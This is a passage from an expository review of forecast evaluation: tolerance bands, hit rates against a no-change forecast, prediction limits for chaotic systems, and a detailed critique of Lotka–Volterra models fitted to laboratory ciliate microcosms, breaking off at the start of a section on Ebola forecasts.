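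Guest and colleagues proposed a margin that is close to two-fold for strong interactions and much narrower for weak ones. *Physiologically based pharmacokinetic modelling to predict the clinical effect of CYP3A inhibitors/inducers* gives the formula. For an observed ratio *R*, the prediction has to lie between *R*/*L* and *R* × *L*, where

$$L=\frac{\delta+2(R-1)}{R}$$

The constant *δ* allows for ordinary variability and is 1.25 in that study. For ratios below one, *R* is the reciprocal. The accepted range is 0.8 to 1.25 for an observed ratio of 1, and 2.7 to 9.25 for an observed ratio of 5. A prediction of "no interaction" still passes for observed ratios up to 1.5, compared with 2 under the two-fold rule. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, so the hit rate of "no interaction" is still worth reporting.

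The effect of the stricter limits depends on the data. *Coproporphyrin I PBPK model in the open systems pharmacology suite* reports that 27 of 30 predicted exposure ratios were within two-fold and 25 of 30 were within the stricter limits of Guest and colleagues.

### Several variables at once

An ecosystem model forecasts several species, and a manager may need all of the forecasts to be right. If a model hits each of five species 60% of the time and the hits are independent, the chance of hitting all five is

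$$0.6^5 \approx 0.08$$

To hit all five species at once 60% of the time, the model would need to hit each one about 90% of the time. The no-change forecast has to meet the same requirement. If the species are independent, it would hit all five about 60% of the time with log changes of 0.15, but only about 2% of the time with log changes of 0.40.

Forecast errors in an ecosystem are rarely independent. A model that overestimates the prey will probably overestimate the predator too. If the model tends to hit several species at once, the joint hit rate is above 8%, and it can reach 60% if the model always hits all five species or none. If the misses tend to fall on different species each time, the joint rate can be below 8%. The single-species hit rates don't determine the joint rate, so an evaluator has to count joint hits directly, for both the model and the no-change forecast.

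Lubiana Botelho and colleagues modeled laboratory ecosystems of three to five species and counted hits for each species separately and for all species together, using bands of 10%, 25% and 50%. Their models did much worse on the joint count. In physics, *Tailored minimal reservoir computing* (2025) also uses a joint requirement, counting a forecast of a chaotic system as valid only while every variable is within one standard deviation of its true value.

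### Low forecasts and small numbers

Percentage error is asymmetric because a forecast of a positive quantity can be too low by at most 100% but too high by any amount. If a population grows from 100 to 130, the no-change forecast of 100 is 23% too low, so it counts as a hit under the 25% band. If the population instead shrinks by the same factor, to 77, the forecast is 30% too high and counts as a miss.

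As a result, forecasters can raise their hit rate by forecasting low. If outcomes are spread symmetrically around the last value on a log scale, the forecast with the most hits in a 50% band is about 13% below the last value. When log changes have a standard deviation of 0.40, lowering every forecast by that much raises the hit rate from 80% to 83%. The effect is small for a 25% band, where the best forecast is only 3% below the last value. Tofallis shows in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* that average percentage error also systematically favours methods whose predictions are too low. He recommends the logarithm of the prediction divided by the outcome, which treats predicting double the outcome and predicting half of it as equally large errors. A band can do the same if it accepts forecasts within a set factor of the outcome, as the two-fold rule does.

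A band of 25% around a count of 4 allows an error of only one animal, for the same reason that percentage errors become very large when outcomes are close to zero. Lubiana Botelho and colleagues acknowledge that their bands allow less absolute error for small populations, and argue that this often suits conservation, where accuracy matters most for small or threatened populations. That is a fair reason to want accuracy, but chance limits how accurate a forecast of a small count can be.

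Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, explain this limit for supermarket sales. They work for Blue Yonder, a company that sells such forecasts. If many customers each have a small, independent chance of buying a product, its daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. When the mean is 1, sales differ from it by 0.74 on average, so even a forecaster who knows the mean exactly has an average error of 74%. When the mean is 100, the average error is 8%. Tichy and colleagues therefore regard an error of about 70% as excellent for a product that sells once a day, and 20% as disappointing for one that sells 100 times a day. They argue that fixed targets, such as calling 5% good and 70% unacceptable, are meaningless without the scale of the counts.

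The same distribution limits hit rates. With a 25% band, a forecaster who always forecasts the true mean would hit about 37% of the time when the mean is 1, 64% when it is 10 and 98% when it is 100. A model that hits common species more often than rare ones may therefore be equally good at forecasting both.

Tichy and colleagues group forecasts by size and grade each group against the lowest error that chance allows. The Poisson distribution doesn't always give a usable estimate of that error. At Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, about 87.5% of items sold are bought singly, so the distribution is only slightly too narrow. It fails for bathroom tiles, which customers buy in large numbers or not at all. It probably has a similar problem with counts of animals that live in herds or swarms.

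### The size of the misses

Suppose model A misses every outcome by 20%, while model B misses nine outcomes by 5% and one by 30%. With a tolerance band of 25%, A has a hit rate of 100% and B has 90%. But the root mean square error is 20% for A and about 11% for B, so B is better by that measure. Narrowing the band to 10% also puts B ahead, because A's hit rate falls to zero while B's stays at 90%.

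Model C is also off by 5% on nine outcomes, but it is off by 300% on the tenth. Its hit rate is 90%, the same as B's, although anyone who relied on the tenth forecast would have been much worse off with C. The hit rate doesn't measure how far the misses were from the band or how close the hits were to the outcome.

Plotting the hit rate against the width of the tolerance band, from zero upwards, shows the full distribution of the absolute percentage errors. Separate curves for the model and the no-change forecast show at which widths the model has the higher hit rate.

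### Choosing the width

The best reason to choose a particular width is that a larger error would change a decision. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. In models that couple the land with the atmosphere, soil temperature errors above 3 °C are known to make the interaction between the two unstable, so 3 °C is a natural tolerance. Foresters sort stands of trees into yield classes by expected timber harvest, and a forecast of tree height that is off by more than the gap between neighbouring classes would put the stand in the wrong class.

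Wesselkamp and colleagues applied the second tolerance to a forest model for 269 sites in the city forest of Freiburg, Germany. The forecasts started when the trees were 45 years old and ran for 65 years. For Douglas fir, the average error exceeded the tolerance from the start. If they had allowed an error of two yield classes instead of one, three of the five tree species would have stayed within the tolerance for all 65 years. The conclusion about how far ahead the model is usable therefore depends heavily on whether one class or two is the right margin for a forester. (The comparison heights were not repeated measurements. Wesselkamp and colleagues reconstructed them from one inventory and regional growth tables.)

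Measurement error limits how narrow a tolerance band can sensibly be. If counts are typically off by 10%, even a forecast exactly equal to the true population would fall within 10% of the count only about 68% of the time, but within 25% more than 98% of the time. With the 10% band, many of the misses would come from counting errors, which a better model could not prevent.

Whether a band can separate a good model from a no-change forecast depends on the usual change per step. With log changes of 0.15, a perfect model can beat the no-change forecast by only ten percentage points on the 25% band, but by fifty on the 10% band. *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* recommends the errors of the no-change forecast as a simple measure of how much error is unavoidable, but they overstate it if the series has a trend or a cycle that a model could predict.

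A tolerance band that suits the decision can be too wide for a sensitive test. A manager may need forecasts accurate only to within 25%, on a series where the no-change forecast achieves this 90% of the time. The evaluator could narrow the band to make the test more sensitive, but the manager would gain little from the better model. In that case, the more useful finding is that the last count is already accurate enough for the decision.

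### Why models cannot match data to within measurement error

A scientist might want to avoid choosing a width by requiring the model to agree with the data to within the measurement error. This sounds reasonable, but a short calculation shows that every imperfect model fails on average. Let *x* be the true value. The observation is *x* + *v*, where the measurement error *v* has mean zero and variance *R*, and the model's value is *x* + *d*, where *d* is the model's own error. The average squared difference between model and observation is

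$$E\bigl[(d-v)^2\bigr]=E[d^2]-2E[dv]+E[v^2]=E[d^2]+R$$

The middle term disappears because the measurement error averages zero whatever the model's error is. Since *d*² can't be negative, the model typically differs from the data by more than the measurement error unless the model is perfect. For example, if a thermometer is typically off by 2 °C and a model by 0.5 °C, they typically differ by 2.06 °C. The model fails the requirement even though it is four times as accurate as the thermometer.

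The calculation holds for held-out points. The model can pass on the data used for fitting, because fitting pulls the curve towards the measurement errors and makes *d* and *v* positively correlated. A model with enough parameters could match the fitted data perfectly. It would then meet the requirement despite being overfitted, whereas an excellent model tested on new data would fail.

A tolerance several times as large as the measurement error avoids the problem. Benzekry, Lamont and colleagues (2014), in *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth*, used three standard deviations. They injected cancer cells into mice and measured the tumours with calipers. To find the measurement error, they measured some of the tumours twice within a few minutes. The error grew with the volume *V*, but less than proportionally, and they described its standard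 deviation as

$$0.21\,V^{0.84}$$

with *V* in cubic millimetres. Below 83 mm³ they held it constant, because calipers can't measure very small tumours precisely. Three standard deviations are about 21% of the volume at 1,000 mm³, 25% at 300 mm³ and 31% at 83 mm³. At 20 mm³ they are more than 100%. The constant part prevents the band from becoming impossibly narrow near zero, as a percentage band does.

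If a model forecast the true volume exactly, normally distributed measurement errors would put the observation outside this band only about 0.3% of the time. Nearly every miss is therefore due to the model. But the band is wide enough to hide moderate errors, because a forecast two standard deviations from the true volume would still be a hit about 84% of the time.

Benzekry and colleagues fitted growth models to the first few measurements of each tumour and forecast the later ones, using data from 20 mice with lung tumours and 34 with breast tumours. For the breast tumours, a model of exponential growth followed by linear growth had an average hit rate of 83.8% over horizons of up to 12 days, about 20 percentage points ahead of the next best model. For the lung tumours, every model averaged below 45%. The generalized logistic model, which adds an exponent to the logistic equation, fitted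 both data sets most closely but had the lowest average hit rate on both.

Information from other mice considerably improved predictions when there were few measurements. Benzekry and colleagues fitted a model to ten mice with lung tumours, then fitted it to three measurements from each of the other mice, with a penalty for parameters far from the average of the first ten. They repeated this with 100 random divisions of the mice. For one model, in which growth is proportional to a power of the volume, the success rate for predicting the whole remaining curve rose from 14.9% to 62.7%. They warn that the improvement would probably be smaller in patients, whose tumours vary more than those of laboratory mice.

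Benzekry and colleagues did not calculate hit rates for a no-change forecast, which would have helped to interpret one of their findings. The models forecast the next day's volume of lung tumours much better late in growth, when they scored 12 to 15 hits in 16 mice, than early on. The researchers suggest that late growth curves bend less, which makes the parameters easier to estimate. But tumours also grow more slowly relative to their size as they get larger. At the average late volume of about 1,245 mm³, a no-change forecast would have been a hit for any tumour that had grown by less than about 25% since the day before. Some of the improvement may therefore come from slower growth.

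### Tolerance bands and prediction intervals

An evaluator can check whether the data fall within the uncertainty of the forecast, rather than whether the model falls within the uncertainty of the data. Suppose a model forecasts 120 animals, with a 90% prediction interval from 100 to 140. A count of 128 is consistent with the forecast, however precisely the observers counted. If the counting error is large, the forecaster has to include it in the interval. For example, if the forecast and counting errors are independent, with standard deviations of 10 and 5, the standard deviation for the count is √125, or about 11.

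The user of a forecast sets a tolerance band to express how much error is acceptable, while the forecaster gives a prediction interval to express how uncertain the forecast is. If the model forecasts 120 with an interval from 40 to 300 and the outcome is 200, the interval contains the outcome, but the forecast is useless to a manager who needs it to be accurate to within 25%. If the interval runs from 118 to 122 and the outcome is 125, the forecast is accurate enough for the manager, although the interval was too narrow to include the outcome.

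A higher hit rate is always better for a tolerance band, but 90% prediction intervals should contain about 90% of outcomes. If they contain every outcome over many forecasts, they are too wide.

Some studies check both the range of a model's predictions and their averages. *Evaluating tigecycline dosing for hospital-acquired pneumonia patients* simulated 100 virtual patients for each trial of an antibiotic. It required the measured concentrations to fall within the 90% interval of the simulations, and the predicted average peak and total exposure to be within two-fold of the measured averages. The first check would accept a model with a very wide spread among its virtual patients, and the second tests only the averages.

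The measured average is uncertain as well, especially in a small trial. *Application of a physiologically based pharmacokinetic model to predict isoniazid disposition* therefore calculates the tolerance from the variability among patients and the number of participants. For total exposure to the tuberculosis drug isoniazid, the accepted range was 0.85 to 1.17 times the observed average in people who break the drug down at an intermediate rate, and 0.50 to 1.97 times in those who break it down slowly. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid rejecting a model because of noise in the trial. But a model then passes more easily where the data are poor, and the width of the range doesn't depend on how much error a doctor could accept.

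### The time until the error is too large

A hit rate is the share of forecasts that are within the tolerance at a fixed horizon. An evaluator can also measure how long a forecast stays within the tolerance. Researchers who work on chaotic systems call this duration the valid prediction time and usually give it in Lyapunov times. A small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in one Lyapunov time.

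The choice of threshold again affects the result. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) uses an error of 0.3 on data scaled to a standard deviation of one, and *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (Schötz and Boers, 2025) uses 0.5 standard deviations. *A tensor network approach for chaotic time series prediction* (2025) uses 0.2, but divides the error by the average distance between two states of the system instead of the standard deviation. That distance can be up to √2 times as large as the standard deviation, so a threshold of 0.2 may be close to 0.3 standard deviations.

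Schötz and Boers give a rule for converting between thresholds when the model is good enough for errors to grow at the system's own rate:

$$T_{\varepsilon_2}\approx T_{\varepsilon_1}+\ln\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_1}$$

Here *T* is the valid prediction time in Lyapunov times and *ε* is the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 adds about half a Lyapunov time. *Position* (2026), a call for more use of dynamical systems theory in forecasting, describes a valid prediction time approaching one Lyapunov time as desirable for a chaotic system. By that standard, half a Lyapunov time is a large difference, and the paper advises treating such results with great care.

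The threshold matters much less for simulated data without noise. Schötz and Boers fitted polynomials to data from the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a standard example of chaos. Their forecasts stayed valid for 36 Lyapunov times, and for 105 when they supplied the data with extra digits. The best earlier result was about 13. Such long forecasts are possible because, by the rule above, the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶) takes about 35 Lyapunov times to grow to 0.5. An error of 1% in the starting state takes only about four, even if the equations are exactly right. Valid prediction times from noise-free simulations are therefore a poor guide to how far ahead the same method could forecast measured data.

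Messenger, Dwyer and Dukic (2024), in *Weak-Form Inference for Hybrid Dynamical Systems in Ecology*, apply a similar measure to simulated outbreaks of the spongy moth, a forest insect, and the virus that kills it. They count the generations until the cumulative error passes 50%, a threshold they chose because the forecasts visibly departed from the true curve at about that point. The forecasts lasted an average of 45 generations when the simulated measurements within each season had 2.5% noise, 32 with 5% noise, and 10 with 10% noise. These figures are optimistic for a real forest, since the yearly totals had no noise and the forecasts started from the exact population sizes. The cumulative error also averages over all generations so far, so a long accurate stretch can keep it below 50% after the latest forecasts have become poor.

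The no-change forecast also has a threshold time. In the Baltic plankton study described earlier, it stayed within the threshold longer than the food-web model did for three of the four groups, which the model's threshold times alone would not have shown. Wesselkamp and colleagues therefore distinguish an absolute forecast limit, when the error exceeds a chosen tolerance, from a relative limit, when the model stops beating a reference forecast. If a model reaches its relative limit first, its forecasts between the two limits are still accurate enough to use but no better than the reference.

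## The test applied to ecosystem models in microcosms

Conservation managers use ecosystem models to predict, for example, how native animals will respond if rangers remove an invasive predator from an island. Such predictions are hard to check in the field, where counts are few and noisy and nobody can repeat the experiment. Lubiana Botelho and colleagues therefore tested ecosystem models on microcosms, small laboratory ecosystems. The fitted models matched the earlier counts closely but predicted the final count no better than the no-change forecast did.

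### Bottles of ciliates

The microcosms came from an earlier experiment. *Biodiversity increases and decreases ecosystem stability* (Pennekamp, Pontarp and colleagues, 2018) describes 690 bottles, each containing 100 ml of liquid and one to six species of ciliates, which are single-celled organisms. All six species eat bacteria. The bottles stood in incubators at six constant temperatures from 15 to 25 °C. To count the ciliates, the experimenters stirred a bottle and filmed a sample under a microscope for five seconds, and software identified the species.

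Lubiana Botelho and colleagues used 110 of the bottles, each with three to five species. They left out bottles with fewer species and all those containing *Tetrahymena thermophila*, which declined rapidly under all conditions.

They describe the data as daily counts over 19 days. But Pennekamp and colleagues report that the 19 samples covered 40 days, with sampling daily in the first week and three times a week after that. The step from the 18th sample to the 19th was therefore probably two or three days. Ciliates can reproduce within hours or days, so one step may span several generations, far more than a one-year forecast for a fox population would.

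### Fitting the Lotka–Volterra equations

The model is the generalised Lotka–Volterra model, which ecologists commonly fit to data of this kind. It has one equation for each of the *S* species:

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\frac{dn_i}{dt}=r_i+\sum_{j=1}^{S}a_{ij}\,n_j+p_i(t)$$

The left side is the growth per head of species *i*. The growth rate *r<sub>i</sub>* is what that growth would be if every species were rare. Each interaction strength *a<sub>ij</sub>* is how much one individual of species *j* raises the growth per head of species *i*, or lowers it if the value is negative. A species also affects itself through *a<sub>ii</sub>*, usually by crowding. With a single species and *a* equal to −*r*/*K*, the equation is the logistic equation. The last term, *p<sub>i</sub>*, represents an intervention such as culling and is zero during fitting.

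A model of *S* species has *S* growth rates, *S*² interaction strengths and *S* starting abundances. That makes 15 parameters for three species and 35 for five. The first 18 samples contain 54 counts for three species, or 3.6 per parameter, and 90 counts for five species, or about 2.6 per parameter.

Lubiana Botelho and colleagues measured fit by the sum of squared deviations, after dividing each species' counts by their average so that the most common species would not dominate the sum. They started the search for the smallest sum from many random sets of parameter values, and different starting values led to different end points. They discarded parameter sets in which a species died out, kept the best tenth of the remaining fits, and continued until they had 500 fitted models for each bottle. They did not choose a single best fit because its slightly smaller sum might depend on the fit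 measure, the search method or the particular data.

The 500 models for a bottle look equally good when plotted against the counts, but they may not be equally plausible. They were selected as the best tenth of the search results, not by a statistical criterion. With 57 counts (three species, 19 samples) and independent, normally distributed errors, a fit with a 20% larger sum of squares makes the data about 180 times less probable, yet few readers would notice the difference in a plot. This calculation is less reliable if the errors are correlated from one sample to the next. Counting all 500 models equally could therefore exaggerate how much the plausible ones disagree.

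### Forecasting the last sample

For the forecasting test, Lubiana Botelho and colleagues fitted the models to the first 18 samples and forecast the 19th. They scored the 50 best fits for each bottle with tolerance bands of 10%, 25% and 50%.

For single species, fewer than half of the 50 fits in each experiment came within 10% of the count, and in most experiments fewer than ten did. Many fits came within 25% for at least one species. The supplement describes the results as "even vaguely reliable" only when the margin is widened to 50%.

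The results for whole communities were much worse. The 50 fits for each of the 110 bottles gave 5,500 forecasts of a complete community. None was within 25% for every species, and almost none was within 50%. Lubiana Botelho and colleagues do not give a hit rate for the no-change forecast, so we can't tell from the models' hit rates alone whether the models did badly or the last step was hard to forecast.

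They did compare relative errors, using the best-fitting model for each bottle. The no-change forecast had a slightly lower median error and a smaller variance. They describe this result as "inaccurate forecasts, compared to simple null models" in the main text, but write in the supplement that the null model "performs as well as the ecosystem models".

The difference may matter less than it seems, because of how the supplement defines the error:

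$$R_E=\frac{n^{\text{model}}-n^{\text{observed}}}{n^{\text{observed}}}$$

This formula keeps the sign of each error. If the comparison also used signed errors, the median mainly shows whether the forecasts tended to be too high or too low. Errors of −60%, 0% and +60% have a median of zero, while three errors of +5% have a median of 5%, although the second set of forecasts is much better. The variance would then be a better measure of accuracy than the median, and it was smaller for the no-change forecast. Since overestimates have no upper limit, a few fitted curves that rose steeply could account for much of the models' larger variance.

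Both wordings are therefore defensible. The ecosystem models did no better on either measure, although Lubiana Botelho and colleagues had expected them to win easily if they were worth using. But the published comparison doesn't show that the models were usually worse. Counting how often each forecast came closer would help settle that. The 110 bottles give at least 330 pairs of forecasts, enough for a sign test, although bottles with the same species at the same temperature are not fully independent.

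### Interventions and interactions

Managers often need to know only whether an intervention will leave a species better or worse off. To test whether fitted models can predict this, Lubiana Botelho and colleagues used the 500 models for each bottle to simulate a lasting reduction of one species, by changing *p<sub>i</sub>* from zero after the last sample. They ran each model for three more steps with and without the intervention, and recorded whether each other species ended up higher or lower with it. They called a prediction unambiguous if at least 85% of the models agreed on the direction.

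By that rule, 91% of the predictions were ambiguous. The models did agree that reducing a species would leave fewer of that species, which can be predicted without an ecosystem model.

The fitted interaction strengths were just as uncertain. Two species compete if each reduces the other's growth, are mutualists if each increases it, and are predator and prey if the effects have opposite signs. The 500 models clearly agreed on one of these types for fewer than 1% of the pairs. This test is strict because both signs have to match. If 90% of the models agreed on each sign and the signs were independent, only 81% would agree on the type. Even so, the fits failed to identify the ciliates as competitors, although Pennekamp and colleagues describe them as competing species that all feed on the same bacteria.

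None of the bottles received an actual intervention, so the 91% measures how often the models disagreed, not how often they were wrong. The study also does not show that the other 9% of predictions were right.

### Why good fits disagree

Suppose the growth of species A in a bottle depends on species B and C, whose abundances have stayed equal as they rose and fell. In one fitted model, the effect of B on A is −0.5 and the effect of C is +0.3. In another, these values are swapped. Both models give a combined effect on A of −0.2 when B and C each have an abundance of 1, and −0.4 when each has an abundance of 2, so they fit all the counts from this bottle equally well.

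If a manager halves B from 1 to 0.5 while C stays at 1, the combined effect on A in the first model rises from −0.2 to +0.05, so A grows faster. In the second model, it falls from −0.2 to −0.35, so A grows more slowly. The models disagree about the intervention because it changes B alone, whereas B and C had always moved together before.

This problem, called non-identifiability, explains both the ambiguous interventions and the unidentified interactions. Five species have 25 interaction strengths, and 19 samples of smoothly changing populations leave many combinations whose effects nearly cancel out. In the example, counts from a second bottle without species B would show which model is right.

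Non-identifiability explains the poor forecasts less directly. The two models in the example forecast the same future for A as long as B and C move together. If B and C stop moving together, a difference of 0.2 per step in growth per head makes one forecast about 1.8 times as large as the other after three steps.

Lubiana Botelho and colleagues give an example from a three-species bottle. Two fitted models with similar parameters (a correlation of 0.9) made quite different forecasts for two of the species within three steps, while two others with very different parameters (a correlation of −0.25) made similar forecasts. A modeller who uses local sensitivity analysis, changing each parameter slightly to see whether the conclusions hold, can therefore miss a distant set of parameters that fits the data just as well and leads to the opposite advice.

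### Other possible reasons for the poor forecasts

The models' forecasts also started from the fitted curves, which did not pass through every count, whereas the no-change forecast started from the last count. Some of the models' error may therefore come from their starting state.

The equations also leave out the ciliates' food. Pennekamp and colleagues grew a bacterium in the liquid as food for all the ciliates, and added two wheat seeds to each bottle to release nutrients slowly. Total ciliate biomass rose during the first week and then declined for the next five, perhaps because food became scarce. The logistic equation can't produce a rise followed by a decline. The Lotka–Volterra equations for several species can, but only through the species' effects on themselves and one another. The fitted interactions may therefore partly reflect the effects of the bacteria that the equations omit.

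The sampling schedule could have had a similar effect. If the fitting treated all samples as one day apart, a population that steadily lost 10% a day would seem to lose 10% per step in the first week and 19% or 27% per step after that, when samples were two or three days apart. Fitting the equations to this apparent acceleration would require interactions that did not exist.

The study judged the 50 fits one at a time, whereas a forecaster might average them. If four fits forecast 60, 80, 130 and 150 and the outcome is 100, none is within 10%, but their average is 105. Their mean squared error is 1,350, while the squared error of the average is 25. The difference, 1,325, is the variance of the four forecasts. Averaging helps only to the extent that the fits miss in different directions. If they all overestimate a declining species, the average will too. Lubiana Botelho and colleagues compared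 only the best fit with the no-change forecast, so an average might have done better.

Each bottle also had only one held-out point, at one horizon. This last step came during the general decline in biomass, and the result might have been different in the first week, when the populations were growing and a no-change forecast would usually have been too low.

Pennekamp and colleagues also grew every species alone and in every possible pair, at all six temperatures, but the study did not use these data. A modeller could estimate each species' growth rate and self-limitation from the single-species bottles, and the interactions from the two-species bottles. For a five-species community, this would cover all the parameters except the starting abundances. Lubiana Botelho and colleagues wanted to treat the data as an applied ecologist would, and a manager rarely has such experiments. Their result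 therefore concerns what a modeller can learn from the record of a single community, not how well the equations could forecast with the best available parameters.

### The published version and its critics

*Ecology Letters* published a revised version of the study in 2025. Two fisheries scientists, Woodstock and Harris (2025), soon objected in *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions* that the study's title dismisses a whole class of models based on evidence from one kind. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a predator's consumption rises without limit in proportion to the abundance of its prey. Real predators get full, need time to handle their prey, and have more trouble finding prey that hide. The models fisheries scientists commonly use account for this. Woodstock and Harris also mention fitting methods that penalise overfitting, and models restricted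 to the few species that matter for a decision.

Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, reply that they had already tried several such remedies in the published study. They had penalised overfitting, used a statistical criterion to select among models, made the equations more nonlinear, and changed the measure of fit, but none of these improved the models' performance. They doubt that adding limits on consumption would solve the problem, because extra parameters usually make non-identifiability worse.

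Lubiana Botelho and colleagues narrow the claim in their reply, however, writing that they did not and could not claim that all ecosystem models are unreliable, and that one study can't show how common the problem is. They also accept that the equations may have misrepresented the microcosms. They still describe the system as fully observed, with all species accounted for, but that is true of the ciliates, not the bacteria. The objection about feeding applies more to the missing bacteria than to the ciliates, which do not prey on one another in this experiment.

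Woodstock and Harris point to ecosystem models that have passed formal reviews and that managers use. One helps managers set reference points for forage fish catches off the US Atlantic coast, and another helps them account for the effects of toxic algal blooms in managing gag grouper. They write that such models have improved population forecasts when combined with ordinary stock assessments. This is evidence against the "cannot" claim, but Woodstock and Harris report no comparison with a no-change forecast.

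### Simulated ecosystems

Simulations gave a more hopeful result. In *Informing management decisions for ecological networks*, Adams, Sisson and colleagues (2020) generated 1,000 ecosystems of two to nine species from Lotka–Volterra equations with only predator–prey interactions. They simulated 20 years of monitoring, with counts every one, two or four years and measurement errors of 10%, 20% or 40%. They then fitted the same equations to the noisy counts and predicted the effect of eradicating one predator. Bayesian fitting produced a large collection of parameter sets that reflected how probable each was given the data and prior assumptions.

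Forecasts of population size were often very uncertain. In one group of 100 ecosystems with yearly counts and 10% errors, the typical uncertainty after an eradication was 21%, but the central 95% of cases ranged from 3% to 217%. The direction of the effect was easier to predict. More than 70% of the time, the models correctly predicted whether a species would be more or less abundant ten years after an eradication than it would have been without one. This held for every type of network, even with counts only every four years and errors of 40%. Improving the accuracy of counts reduced the uncertainty more than counting more often.

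Adams and colleagues compare the 70% accuracy with the 50% expected from random guessing. That is a weak baseline, because they specified in the fitted models which species ate which. Anyone who knew this would expect prey to benefit when their predator disappears, without looking at the counts. Some of the success may therefore come from the known food web. When the models wrongly included interactions between every species and all those at other levels of the food web, the accuracy fell but stayed above 65%.

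Lubiana Botelho and colleagues argue that tests on simulated data can overstate how well models predict. If the same equations generate the data and then forecast them, the test leaves out the possibility that the equations are wrong. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this and call their set-up a best case, with the correct equations and no random disturbances apart from measurement error. Simulated data could also help to explain the microcosm result. Someone could generate 19 samples from known Lotka–Volterra equations and fit a model to them using the same procedure. If the model still predicted less accurately than the no-change forecast, the amount of data or the fitting would explain the poor result. If it was much more accurate, the problem would more likely be the equations.

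The two studies also contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because one measured agreement and the other accuracy. Suppose that in each of 100 cases, 65% of the fitted models predict the same direction. All 100 predictions would be ambiguous under the 85% rule, but if the share of models is a fair estimate of the probability of that direction, the majority would be right in about 65 cases. An ambiguous prediction can therefore contain some information, although whether the actual ambiguous predictions did can't be determined from the microcosm data.

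### Adding knowledge that is not in the counts

The counts alone cannot determine the parameters, so a modeller may want to use other knowledge as well. *Beyond data* (Vollert, Drovandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. Two members of the microcosm team, Vollert and Jeynes-Smith, worked on the paper. The modeller turns a piece of knowledge into a condition on the model's behaviour, measures how far each parameter set is from meeting it, and keeps the sets that meet the condition and match the data.

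In one example, Vollert and colleagues used a simulated ecosystem of foxes, rabbits, small mammals and vegetation. Ecologists often assume that such species can coexist stably, which in the model means that every species has a positive abundance at equilibrium and that the populations return to that equilibrium after a small disturbance. Vollert and colleagues fitted the Lotka–Volterra equations to yearly counts, with and without requiring these conditions, and then simulated reducing the foxes to 20% of their predicted number.

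With the counts alone, the models predicted that the small mammals were heading for extinction and that controlling foxes would make little difference. With the added conditions, the models predicted a strong recovery. The predicted benefit of fox control therefore depended on an assumption that the counts could not confirm. Vollert and colleagues do not compare forecasts of held-out data with a no-change forecast.

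Such conditions help only if they are true. Stable coexistence may be a reasonable assumption for a long-established wild community, but it would be questionable for the ciliates, whose total biomass fell for five weeks. A model of the ciliates might make better use of outside knowledge by requiring that the species compete, since they eat the same food.

### Which species are easier to forecast

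Some species in the microcosms were easier to forecast than others, and Daugaard, Munch and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting in the face of ecological complexity*, studied why. They ran 18 larger microcosms with bacteria, algae, ciliates and rotifers for 154 days, half at a constant temperature and half at a fluctuating one. They took 66 samples from each, more than three times as many as in the ciliate bottles, and also counted the bacteria.

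Daugaard and colleagues' main method was empirical dynamic modelling. It searches the record for earlier times when the ecosystem was in a similar state and bases the forecast on what happened next, rather than using a fixed set of equations. They used the first 44 points to make one-step forecasts of the last 22.

The researchers had expected isolated species to be the easiest to forecast, but species with more interactions had smaller forecast errors. Those species' interactions were also weaker on average. At constant temperature, each additional interaction reduced the error by about 5% of its maximum. The pattern also held when they forecast with neural networks and with a standard statistical method. They suggest that a species with many weak links depends less on any single neighbour. But they compared only eight kinds of organism and used different counting methods for different kinds,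 so they could not completely rule out an effect of the counting method.

In about 90% of cases, the best model used only two to four predictors, and adding more did not improve it. A species that interacted strongly with another was not necessarily a good predictor of it. By contrast, the Lotka–Volterra fits had to estimate every interaction at once.

Daugaard and colleagues scaled their errors so that a value below one means a method beats the long-run mean forecast. Such a value doesn't show that the method beats the no-change forecast, which would itself score about 0.45 if neighbouring values had a correlation of 0.9. They also interpolated the samples to equal intervals and removed the trend before dividing the series, so the earlier data contained a little information from later samples.

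*Mixed Evidence for Species Diversity Affecting Ecological Forecasts* (2025) tests whether the number of species affects forecasts and finds no consistent answer. *Beyond single-species models* (2025) compares two statistical models of wild rodents, a simpler one and one that includes links between species. The model with links gave better hindcasts in most tests, but did slightly worse when the training data ended just before a drought changed which rodents were common. Both models used environmental conditions recorded later, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. The result still shows that information about other species can improve forecasts, even though the Lotka–Volterra fits did not extract it from 19 samples of ciliates.

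## Epidemic, fishery and climate models against no change

Hospitals plan beds around epidemic forecasts, fishery commissions set catch limits from stock models, and governments use climate projections to set emission targets. Researchers in all three fields have compared their models with a no-change forecast. Many of the models are mechanistic: their equations describe the causes of change. They have done best when the series changed a lot between the date the forecast was made and the date it was for. Over a few weeks of an epidemic or a few years of global temperature, the two are much closer in accuracy, and the no-change forecast sometimes wins.

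### Ebola in Sierra Leone

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 caused almost 30,000 reported cases. In the summer of 2014, one widely publicised forecast warned of up to 1.4 million cases by early 2015 without further intervention. A research group in London began publishing weekly local forecasts that November. In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) checked the group's forecasting method for Western Area in Sierra Leone, one of the worst-hit areas.

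Their model is of the SEIR type, which divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered or dead. The transmission rate *β* sets how quickly infectious people infect others. Funk and colleagues let it drift from day to day:

$$d\log\beta_t=\sigma\,dW_t$$

Here *W* is a random walk and *σ* sets how fast the rate can drift. They call the model semi-mechanistic because the SEIR equations describe how infection spreads, but nothing in the model explains why transmission changes. They refitted the model every week to the cases so far. In the version they later judged best, the forecast kept the transmission rate at its latest estimate.

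They compared this version with three simpler models. The first used the same SEIR equations with a single transmission rate for the whole epidemic. The second predicted no change in the weekly number of cases. The third was autoregressive, meaning a statistical model that forecasts from recent values. The table gives the average error of each model's central forecast, in cases per week.

| Model | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 3 weeks ahead |
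|---|---|---|---|
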